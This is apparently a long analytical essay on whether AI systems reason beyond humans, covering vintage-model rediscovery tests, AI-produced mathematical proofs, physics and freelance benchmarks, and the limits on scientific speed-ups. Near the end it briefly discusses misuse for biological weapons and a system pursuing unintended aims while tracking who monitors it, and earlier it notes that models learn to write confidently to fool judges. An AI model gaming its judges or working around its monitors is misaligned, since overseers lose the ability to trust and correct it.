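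Reasoning about a fall also may not require having felt one. Einstein's argument uses the fact that everything in a closed room falls at the same rate, which one can learn from a book. Machina Mirabilis was given the lift thought experiment in words and still made no progress. This suggests that it lacked the ability to follow the idea through, which Zahavy thinks better models have.

An experiment by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gives Zahavy better support. As 张 describes it, they trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something useful about the orbits, but it found shortcuts instead of the single law behind the data. The force laws it picked up differed from one system to the next, and all were wrong. But the model had studied only orbits, without the mathematics and physics that a large language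 model reads, while Newton had both Euclid and Kepler's laws to work from.

Mullainathan is more impressed by an AI system that in May 2026 disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and calls the result real conceptual progress. The system introduced some small new abstractions but also relied on ideas already in the literature. Zahavy's paper is mainly about physics and allows that invention in mathematics may work differently, so the result does not directly contradict it. The result still makes a general inability to form new concepts less plausible.

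Zahavy allows that AI might make the jump, and suggests giving systems a "world model", a simulation in which they can act and see what happens, so that they could cut the cable of an imaginary lift themselves. His argument is therefore about systems that learn only from text. It rests on one famous case in which every later step is now known, which is too little evidence to call the limit structural.

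### A test that would settle more

Larger vintage models would make failures more informative. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 that summer. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to match the original ChatGPT of 2022 but only about a thirtieth of what DeepSeek used in 2026. The original ChatGPT made no important discoveries even with modern knowledge, so a vintage equivalent is unlikely to discover general relativity.

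Because the supply of old text is limited, it is better to start with smaller discoveries. A model trained only on text up to 1680 could try to derive the inverse-square law from the work of Kepler and Huygens. One trained on text up to 1904 could try to derive the photoelectric equation, and then special relativity. If a model fails even at the easy steps, its failure at relativity means little. Developers could also choose a much later cutoff, such as 2015, and test for discoveries made since. This would exclude the famous revolutions, but trillions of tokens exist from before that date, so the model could be nearly as good as a modern one.

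A series of models with different cutoffs would help to detect leakage. Luo and colleagues mention one such series, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. If models trained on text up to 1890, 1900 and 1904 all produced the photoelectric equation equally well, leaked text would be the likely explanation, because the clues improved over those years. If scores instead rose as the clues accumulated, before anyone had published the answer, reasoning would be more likely.

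Pretraining also makes the test harder for vintage models. A base model predicts what people of its time would have written, and in 1900 hardly anyone would have written that moving clocks run slow. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes the writer Adam Mastroianni, who imagines a super-smart AI in ancient Greece replying that nobody can land on the moon because the moon is a god. But the philosopher Anaxagoras taught in the fifth century BC that the moon is made of earth, so everything the Greeks wrote would include both views, and a model trained on it would need some reason to give the unpopular one.

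Reinforcement learning on old problems could teach a vintage model to reason at length before researchers test whether it can make discoveries. Mathematics and physics questions from nineteenth-century Cambridge examinations would be suitable, because a computer can check many of the answers without a modern model as judge. Researchers could also compare the model's results when it thinks briefly and at length, and when it has one attempt and thousands.

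When a model makes thousands of attempts, its answers need to be judged strictly. If a judge wrongly accepts one bad answer in 200, 10,000 worthless answers will produce 50 apparent rediscoveries. Judges should therefore see the model's answers mixed with failed theories from the same period, without knowing which are which. Requiring numerical results would be better still. If a model using only old text derived a drift of 43 arcseconds a century in Mercury's orbit, without adjusting its assumptions to fit that figure, it would be strong evidence of a real rediscovery.

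## Whether superhuman mathematics carries over to other domains

Vintage models have to rediscover what people already know, but today's strongest models have solved problems that nobody had solved. By December 2026, they plainly exceeded human reasoning at proving or disproving mathematical statements that people had already written down.

In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture that among n points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. In July, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay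 Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The solution took 88 hours, according to Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). A month later, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, along with the proofs about matrix multiplication and the permanent.

Hardly anyone expected progress this fast. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another of the seven Clay problems would be solved by the end of the year.

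### Old and new ideas in the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers. It says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the function equals zero lies on a single line. This limits how irregular the primes can be. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x and li(x) is a standard estimate of it, the hypothesis implies that for x above about 2,700,

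|π(x) − li(x)| < √x × ln x / 8π

(the π on the right is the usual 3.14). There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by at most 1.1 million.

On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof after about six weeks of work with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean and also covers a more general version of the hypothesis.

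The basic plan comes from the late 1960s, when Sergei Stepanov found a new way to prove results like the Riemann hypothesis in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. His method limits how many solutions an equation can have by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a tenfold zero, there are at most 100 solutions. The method doesn't transfer directly to whole numbers, because mathematicians find repeated zeros by taking derivatives, and a whole number has no useful derivative.

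Alpöge's note in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* explains how he and Claude got round this. They began with new ideas from Fourier analysis in a simplified setting, and Alpöge chose the full-scale setting that matched it. Claude then suggested imitating repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, an existing technique for turning one highly symmetrical function into another. It proposed √X lifts for primes up to X, or 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. The plan was also already known, so the new parts were the Fourier ideas and this use of theta lifts.

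That is one participant's account, and Alpöge doesn't yet understand every part of the proof. Outside mathematicians have only begun to study it. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), Jonathan Keating of Oxford compares it with OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement. Keating says the October proof mostly combined ideas people had already toyed with, whereas the new one seems to use "completely different ingredients". The two proofs may have more in common than he suggests, since Alpöge's timeline of the work starts with an OpenAI announcement about Stepanov's method, made the day the company released the quasi-Riemann proof. Keating's colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much of the later proof is deep new theory.

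Mathematicians also invent concepts and decide which questions are worth asking. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields. So even within mathematics, AI has shown superhuman ability at only part of the work.

### Physics problems with definite answers

Theoretical physics uses much of the same mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in subjects ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but a physicist from a neighbouring speciality would need much longer. AI agents attempted all of them without hints, once with web access and once without.

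| Agent | Solved with web access | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web access, Astra cost less than three dollars per problem. Each agent had only one run under each condition, so small differences mean little. Web access changed Astra's result on three problems, always for the better, but if each change were equally likely to be better or worse, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

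Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. A person couldn't understand the notation in one problem without reading the paper it came from. The scores without web access therefore show that the models have stored much of the physics literature in their weights. No physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems, so Astra's advantage comes from broad knowledge as well as good reasoning.

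Extra knowledge sometimes caused errors. When Opus could search the web, it found a relevant paper and used the paper's starting conditions instead of the question's. It didn't make this mistake without web access. Gemini and GLM applied formulas for a five-dimensional spacetime unchanged to a four-dimensional one.

AI had looked much weaker on older physics tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists, most of them at Yale, review the 250 questions from four such tests on which graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The model had made real physics errors on only 12 of them. On 95, the grader had marked a correct answer wrong, and on the other 143, the question or the official answer was faulty. One grading program rejected a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the official answer was written in the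 equivalent form √6P/18.

The 143 faulty questions don't prove that the model was right, since some had no definite answer. On these four tests the physicists also looked only at rejected answers, so they would have missed any wrong answers that the graders accepted. But on CritPt, one of two further tests the team studied, the model scored 87.5% on the 54 questions that the physicists kept, many of them after repairs. Its reported score on all 70 questions had been 32.3%.

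Some of the remaining mistakes look more like careless reading than weak physics. One question asked for the sum of three numbers, which the model correctly found to be 48, 16 and 128. In all four attempts, it then gave 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128 instead of 192.

### Physics problems without a known route

AI agents have done much worse on open problems in physics. Ansari and colleagues tried several with the kind of agents that had succeeded in mathematics, and couldn't fully solve any. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) contains 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics. Astra did best, with an average solve rate of 14.0%, or 11 to 12 problems. This rate can't be compared directly with the 49 out of 50 on *TheoPhysEval*, because open problems vary enormously in difficulty, but experts already knew how to solve the problems in *TheoPhysEval*.

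Chandra and colleagues explain that a physicist has to construct a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into a calculation before there is an answer to check. In their experience, agents are bad at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier one that is still interesting. When asked for new problems, agents tend to dwell on details that people find dull. The researchers say they can't quantify these impressions, which come from using the systems. John Sous, one of the Yale researchers, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*. He calls building a model to explain something confusing "very artistic", and thinks it isn't yet clear whether AI can do research from start to finish.

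### Freelance projects and voting rules

Paid work is further from mathematics, because clients are often vague about what they want. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the human professional did. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. So a model can solve nearly every problem in a set of research-level physics calculations and still do worse than the professional on about four in five freelance projects.

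The gap may be smaller than it looks, because a second professional wouldn't always match the first one either. A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is hard to explain if AI is improving only at mathematics and code.

Answering questions about everyday facts is a different challenge from mathematics. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots before the November midterm elections in the US, in which 14% of their answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit behind the test said it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

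Reasoning alone can't tell a voter when registration closes. The rules differ between states and change between elections, so a chatbot must either have the current rule or recognise that it should look it up. A clerk who is bad at mathematics could give a better answer than the chatbot by checking the county's website.

### Why checkable tasks came first

The usual explanation for this uneven ability is that reinforcement learning works best where attempts are easy to score. Suppose a model makes two attempts at a task and a judge picks the better one. If one attempt is a valid formal proof and the other isn't, a proof checker will always pick the valid one. A judge of business plans might pick the better plan only 60% of the time, so four in ten comparisons would reward the worse plan. A majority vote would need about 65 such judges, each judging independently, to be right 95% of the time.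 If confident writing fools all the judges, adding more votes won't help, and the model will learn to write confidently.

Feedback can also arrive too late to be useful. *Terence Tao*, an interview by Patel, gives the example of Copernicus, whose model put the planets in circular orbits around the Sun. Its predictions were less accurate than those of Ptolemy's older, Earth-centred model. If someone had trained an AI system in 1550 by rewarding accurate predictions, it would have learned to prefer Ptolemy's model.

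Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because anyone can check a voter registration deadline in a minute. Training on last year's deadlines doesn't teach a model this year's. Practice at proofs is more useful because it teaches methods that work on new theorems. Checkable tasks therefore help most when they teach a skill that stays useful, which for voting rules would be looking up the answer.

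Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) suggest a related cause in *Cognitive Dark Matter*. They argue that models lack a training signal for mental functions that are hard to infer from what people do, such as judging one's own thinking and switching flexibly between approaches. If they are right, this lack could explain why agents are slow to abandon a physics problem when they are making no progress.

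It is also unclear how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks. According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a February interview that there was already plenty of such generalisation. Experience with the International Mathematical Olympiad suggests caution. In *Grant Sanderson*, another interview, Patel recalls asking Sanderson, a mathematics educator, three years earlier whether an AI that could win gold at the Olympiad would be able to do anything a person could. Sanderson expected it to be just another benchmark, and he was right.

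### Patel's change of mind and two slower views

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They think this matters for forecasts of recursive self-improvement, because most tests of AI's ability to do AI research use tasks that are easy to verify. When they asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

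Three days after they published this, Patel announced a change of mind. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel accepts that progress in mathematics has favoured the parts that are easy to verify, such as finding counterexamples. But AI companies need only changes that make training cheaper or models smarter, rather than profound new theories. They can measure these improvements, and may be able to find them by persistently searching through and combining known ideas. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, two years before its publication in 2017. Its central idea, attention, was already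 in use.

On this view, skill at proofs doesn't have to spread directly to law or management. AI first has to become superhuman at AI research, and the better systems it produces then overcome the remaining weaknesses. Patel doesn't think these weaknesses are small today. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel calls it "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work.

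The rejected papers count against this argument, but not decisively, because a reviewer wants a convincing explanation of something new, while a company can use a trick that cuts training costs even if nobody can explain it. The papers are better evidence about whether agents can choose a research direction, which companies still need somebody to do. Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, doubts that faster experiments are enough. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips, but doesn't expect this to make them dramatically different in nature.

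Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, questions a later step in Patel's argument, doubting that AI systems with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data could keep improving themselves for long by finding better algorithms (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who took the other side, gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

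Patel's argument is strongest for AI research. Extending it to every field depends on better algorithms also improving the abilities that are hard to score, and the mathematical results provide little evidence for that. Erdil's 20% estimate seems to fit the evidence better than near-certainty in either direction.

### How people can recognise better reasoning

People can confirm that a system reasons better than anyone alive even if they cannot follow its reasoning. Kevin Buzzard, who helped verify the Riemann proof, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians now know the proof is correct without knowing what it is.

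A proof checker shows only that a proof establishes the statement somebody typed in. If the code for the Riemann hypothesis proof had defined the zeta function incorrectly, all 17 million lines could have been valid but useless. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the verifiers therefore used two independent tools to compare the theorem's statement with the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that they also made sure the proof used no unproven assumptions and ran it through several checkers that different people had written in different ways.

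In domains without a proof checker, people can often judge an AI system's reasoning by its results. They can time a program to see whether a new algorithm makes it faster, and they can check a forecaster's record after enough events. Even people who couldn't explain AlphaGo Zero's moves knew it was stronger than its predecessors because it beat them.

Chandra and colleagues first thought that Astra had got several more problems wrong. When they went back to the physicists who had written these problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. All of Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions. This is stronger evidence than if Astra had matched the original solutions, because it can't have copied answers that the experts didn't have.

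A fixed answer key can also hide superhuman ability. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect system scores 95%, while one that repeats all the experts' mistakes scores 100%. In physics, the experts could find their errors by redoing a calculation, but there may be no such calculation for a new economic policy or a long-term business plan.

The evaluation problem that Genewein and colleagues describe is hardest to solve in such fields. People may not recognise a better answer, and if they can't, they cannot train a system to produce one or tell whether it already has. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* points out that harder tasks are often harder to evaluate, and that the worst result is a persuasive plan with many flaws. *OpenProblemBench* used four AI models as judges because nobody had solutions to compare with, so even its 14.0% figure is uncertain.

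Tests also stop being useful once the best systems get nearly everything right. Genewein and colleagues mention a technique called benchmark stitching, which puts the results of many tests on a common scale, so that harder tests can replace easier ones as systems master them. The scale extends only as far as people can write and mark harder tests.

### Results that would show broad transfer

Proving more theorems, even famous ones, would give little evidence about whether AI systems' mathematical ability carries over to other domains. Even the rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index is ambiguous, because companies train their models on office work and design as well as mathematics, so the improvement could have come entirely from practice at similar tasks.

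A controlled experiment would be much more informative. Researchers could take two copies of a model and train one further on only mathematics and code. Professionals who didn't know which copy was which would then compare the two on work such as contracts, event planning and teaching. If the extra training clearly improved this work, and additional training improved it further, that would be direct evidence for Amodei's view. If the copies did equally well, recent models' progress outside mathematics and code probably came from training on many kinds of task.

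In physics, an agent could choose its own question and predict something surprising that a laboratory later measured. It would have to do this more than once to rule out luck. In AI research, reviewers who didn't know who wrote the papers could start accepting agents' work as often as that of good human researchers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly with newer models, so such a change should be visible soon after it happens.

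For paid work, the Remote Labor Index would need a human comparison. If a second group of professionals did the same projects and, say, 60% of their results were at least as good as the originals, a system would have to exceed 60% to count as better than a typical professional. The most convincing result would be one model that passed all these tests without special training for any of them.

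## What a system would need to be useful

A system could pass all of these tests and still take years to cure a disease, because thinking is only part of the work. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei asked what else is scarce once intelligence is plentiful. He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In January 2026 he wrote that such systems might arrive within one to two years, according to Fortune (2026).

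Economists ask how much one more worker adds to a farm's output when the amount of land stays the same. Amodei wants people to ask the same question about intelligence, and he lists five things that can limit how much additional intelligence helps.

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements from accelerators to choose between them.
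- **Complexity.** Even a far better reasoner could predict a chaotic system only a little further ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and distrust can hold back technology that already works.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, however clever its designer.

Amodei expects all of these except physical law to matter less over time, because a capable system will look for ways around them. It might test a drug on cells in a dish instead of waiting for animals to grow, or help design a better accelerator.

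### Thirty-five thousand antibodies

Drug companies that work with Anthropic have already run into the first of these limits. Claude designed about 35,000 antibodies for a food allergy treatment in a month, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs*. In a separate project, an automated laboratory took ten weeks to make and test about 1,010 variants of two antibody fragments. At that rate, testing all 35,000 designs would take more than six years, though nobody needs to test them all. Early experiments on the allergy designs found 20 that could pull the allergy-causing molecule off immune cells, and three of those seemed to do it better than the standard drug.

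Trials in people are slower still. Inc. Russia reports that the founder and only employee of Mithril Medicine, which works on two rare muscle diseases, used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories. He went from an idea to encouraging results in mice in under 18 months, but human trials can't begin before late 2028.

Some human constraints are mostly paperwork, which AI can speed up. At the drug company Enveda, Claude cut the time to check 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents from more than 25 hours to under three. It found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven more.

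Better drugs could also shorten the trials themselves. Amodei argues that trials take so long partly because many drugs barely work. A common rule of thumb is

patients needed in each group ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the drug's benefit, measured in standard deviations of whatever the trial records. A drug with a benefit of 0.1 needs about 1,600 patients in each group, while one with a benefit of 0.5 needs only 64. The smaller trial is much quicker to fill, but it could miss a rare side effect, and no calculation can make a five-year side effect appear in one.

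Amodei predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. One critic objects that this seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best people throughout. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI will probably help build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because intelligence has diminishing returns. This argument is more convincing for medicine than for AI research, where most experiments run on computers.

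### How much faster a project would go

Suppose a project takes ten months, with seven months of thinking and three of experiments. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the seven months shrink to about two days, but the experiments still take three months. In general,

speed-up = 1 / (e/g + (1 − e)/s)

where e is the share of time that experiments take, s is how many times faster the thinking becomes, and g is how many times as efficient the experiments become. Researchers can raise g by choosing experiments that tell them more.

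| Share of time spent on experiments | Thinking 100 times faster | Experiments also 2.3 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 times | 7.3 times |
| 90% | 1.1 times | 2.5 times |

In the ten-month project, even infinitely fast thinking would barely raise the speedup above 3.3. Better experiments cut the total from three months to about six weeks. Reaching Amodei's factor of ten would require experiments about 3.2 times as efficient. The shares in the table are only illustrative, and the real ones must vary a great deal between fields.

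### Where the 2.3 comes from

The figure of 2.3 comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave 20 models eight new AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A second model, the same in every run, wrote the code, so programming skill couldn't explain the differences between the tested models. Each run had up to 40 hours on a single chip.

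Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best attempt on each problem became the standard. To compare a model with the expert who made that attempt, Jaffe and Sherburn took the lower of the model's and the expert's final scores and looked at how much chip time each had needed to reach it. If the expert finished with that score after 40 hours and the model reached it after 20, the model was twice as efficient.

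The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. Its runs cost $282 on average, and a person's cost $9,123. With only eight problems, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. For the ten-month project, this gives a speed-up of between 3.7 and 13 times.

The models' efficiency on these problems, meaning how quickly they reach a given result, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, measured against the experts', has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

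Jaffe and Sherburn also found that none of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component new to the published literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the problems may simply reward skilful combination of known methods. The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored smaller gains, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

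Efficiency at computing experiments may not carry over to the laboratory. In the computing experiments, scoring a solution usually took less than ten minutes and gave a clear number. A biologist may wait weeks for a result and then find that the cells were contaminated, and much of the knowledge needed to prevent this isn't written down. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had been able to see their scores. The sample is too small to be sure of the drop, though a drop is what one would expect.

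Slow experiments give a fast thinker more time to think. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It began to predict results in numbers and to decide in advance when to abandon an experiment. It was 1.38 times as efficient as before, but the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so there may have been no improvement. A laboratory that produces one result a month would allow far more thought.

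People chose all eight problems, so the test didn't measure the ability to pick one worth solving. Anthropic came closer to testing this by showing models pairs of research proposals and asking which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the human verdict 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The company estimates that its researchers would score 77%. The human verdicts could be wrong, since nobody carried out every proposal to see which worked.

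### Asking the right questions

Doctors also have to decide what to find out. If a patient has one of eight equally likely diseases, and each test can confirm or rule out just one of them, the doctor will need more than four tests on average. If each test can split the remaining diseases in half, three are enough.

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, also chooses its own questions and tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes the original evaluation, which turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive puzzles. The system starts with very little information, and each question or test has a realistic cost. Another program provides the answers and test results, inventing plausible results for tests that the patient's doctors never ordered.

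In the full study, which Science published in October 2026, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of these cases, while generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency cases that were more ordinary, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. The system's tests also cost a third to a half as much as the physicians' tests.

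UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that the physicians worked alone, although specialists or whole teams would normally handle the hardest cases. Most of the system's accuracy came from the language model inside it. With just a short prompt, GPT-5 solved 78.9% of the journal cases, at about $8,400 per case. Adding MAI-DxO's procedure, in which several simulated doctors discuss what to do next, raised accuracy by only about four points but cut the cost by around $3,000. The procedure improved a weaker model much more, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

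These results don't show how much of GPT-5's score came from reasoning and how much from knowing about more rare diseases than any generalist does. Some of the journal's published cases may also have been in GPT-5's training data, though this is less likely for the emergency cases, which came from hospital records. In a real hospital, patients forget things and test results take days, so Microsoft plans to try the system at a Boston hospital alongside normal care.

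Choosing from a list of known tests is also easier than noticing that everyone has been recording the wrong thing. Asimov Press gives the example of William Farr, who mapped deaths from cholera in London in the 1840s. Farr thought foul air spread the disease, and found that more people died in low-lying districts. The pattern was real, but it arose because those districts were close to the polluted Thames. A system trained on his records could have predicted which neighbourhoods would suffer most without finding the cause.

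In 1854, the physician John Snow asked which company supplied each house with water. One company drew its water from the sewage-filled part of the Thames, and the houses it supplied had 315 cholera deaths per 10,000. The rate was 37 per 10,000 for houses supplied by a rival that had moved its intake upstream. Snow found this by asking a better question and walking from house to house, without any new instrument.

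### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Scientists already report that AI helps them think of more hypotheses than they can test. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. They also reported spending a lot of time checking AI output. These are the scientists' own estimates, and people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

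Scientists seem to use chatbots mostly for desk work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use.

A laboratory that can test ten ideas a month gains little from having twelve to test instead of ten, unless someone is good at choosing among them. Google DeepMind reports that its Co-Scientist system took two days to propose five explanations for how certain superbugs spread drug resistance. The one it ranked first matched an unpublished result that José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out. The system had an important clue, because the team had reported in 2023 that the genetic elements involved take tails from viruses. With that ranking at the start, researchers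 would still have had to do the experiments, but they might have skipped years of work on wrong ideas.

People disagree about whether science is limited mainly by a shortage of researchers or of experiments. Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* argues that scientists are the most important input to science, and that AI removes the limit on their number. The essay cites an estimate that the expansion of research lowered the average ability of American researchers by 37% to 53%, because most of the ablest people were already researchers. Copying a good AI researcher would increase the number of researchers without this decline in ability.

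AI Snake Oil's *Could AI slow science?* replies, in effect, that more output has not sped up science. The rate at which scientists publish papers rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed. If so, producing papers faster won't help, because the delay is elsewhere. Both views could be right about different fields. Mathematicians don't have to wait for laboratory work, so extra researchers can help immediately, as the proofs of 2026 suggest, whereas drug development already has a long queue for it.

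### Questions that no experiment settles

People would also want a superintelligence's advice on questions that nobody can test, such as how much risk to accept on behalf of future generations. Even physics has no agreed rule for recognising a good theory. Asimov Press considers simplicity and apt analogies as signs of one, but J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, with electrons scattered through a positive sphere like plums in a pudding, had both, and experiments soon refuted it. A mistaken theory of ethics could survive indefinitely because experiments can't test it.

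Some optimists distinguish two kinds of philosophical ability. The weaker kind is skill at complicated factual questions whose answers nobody can check yet, such as whether an AI system would do something that well-informed people would consider terrible. The stronger kind covers all of philosophy, including whether moral claims can be true at all. These optimists expect a superintelligence to have the weaker ability by default, but not necessarily the stronger one, because the weaker ability is useful for many tasks and developers can train it. Developers could give a system small artificial problems to which they know the answers but the system doesn't, and keep the training methods that work best.

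Wei Dai, a computer engineer, has written for years about his worry that AI will speed up technology more than it speeds up philosophy. He thinks people don't understand how they make philosophical progress and so can't easily teach a machine to do it. One writer influenced by Dai put the chance that a superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default, meaning that it wouldn't cause a catastrophe through bad philosophy, at 30% to 40%, even if it sincerely tried to do what people wanted. The writer's main evidence was that OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, had improved much more at mathematics than at personal writing.

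That evidence is old, but ability is still uneven across domains. The pessimists also have a good objection to the artificial problems, since a system could become excellent at untestable questions in particle physics and still misjudge what people would find terrible. The optimists answer that a system that did well in several such fields without training in any of them would probably have the general skill. This is reasonable, and it means the disagreement is partly about how far training carries over, which researchers can test.

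Values are harder, because good reasoning may reveal a conflict without resolving it. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, ten people each have a welfare of 10. Adding ten more people whose lives are just worth living, at 1 each, seems to make nothing worse. Giving all twenty a welfare of 6 then seems to be an improvement, since it raises both the total and equality. But repeating the two steps leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, and the same reasoning ranks it above the ten happy people. Most people find that conclusion very hard to accept. A superintelligence could check every step and find many more conflicts like this one, but philosophers who agree that the steps lead to this conclusion still disagree about which step to reject.

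## What a system would need to be dangerous

The abilities that make a system useful could also do harm in two ways. A person could use its knowledge to carry out a harmful plan, or the system could pursue aims that nobody meant it to have. In the first case, the person supplies the purpose, the physical work and much of the judgement, so a system that only recalls and explains facts may be enough to cause harm. In the second, the system has to make the plan itself and change it when people resist. That takes far more reasoning, as well as knowledge not found in textbooks, such as who is monitoring the system and how.

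### A person with a knowledgeable assistant

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts released in February, describes how AI systems can gather and explain information relevant to biological weapons faster than a beginner could with a search engine. These systems can also supply some tacit knowledge. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists on a test of troubleshooting virology lab work. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would give beginners meaningful help.

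Some experts think the main obstacles are getting equipment and controlled materials and carrying out difficult procedures, rather than a lack of knowledge. Both sides could be right. Suppose a harmful project has six stages, three that depend on knowledge and three that depend on materials and manual skill, and a beginner has a 20% chance of getting through each. The beginner would complete the whole project about once in 15,600 attempts. Perfect advice on the three knowledge stages would raise this to once in 125. A single beginner would still nearly always fail, but if 100 people tried, the chance that at least one succeeded would rise from under 1% to about 55%.

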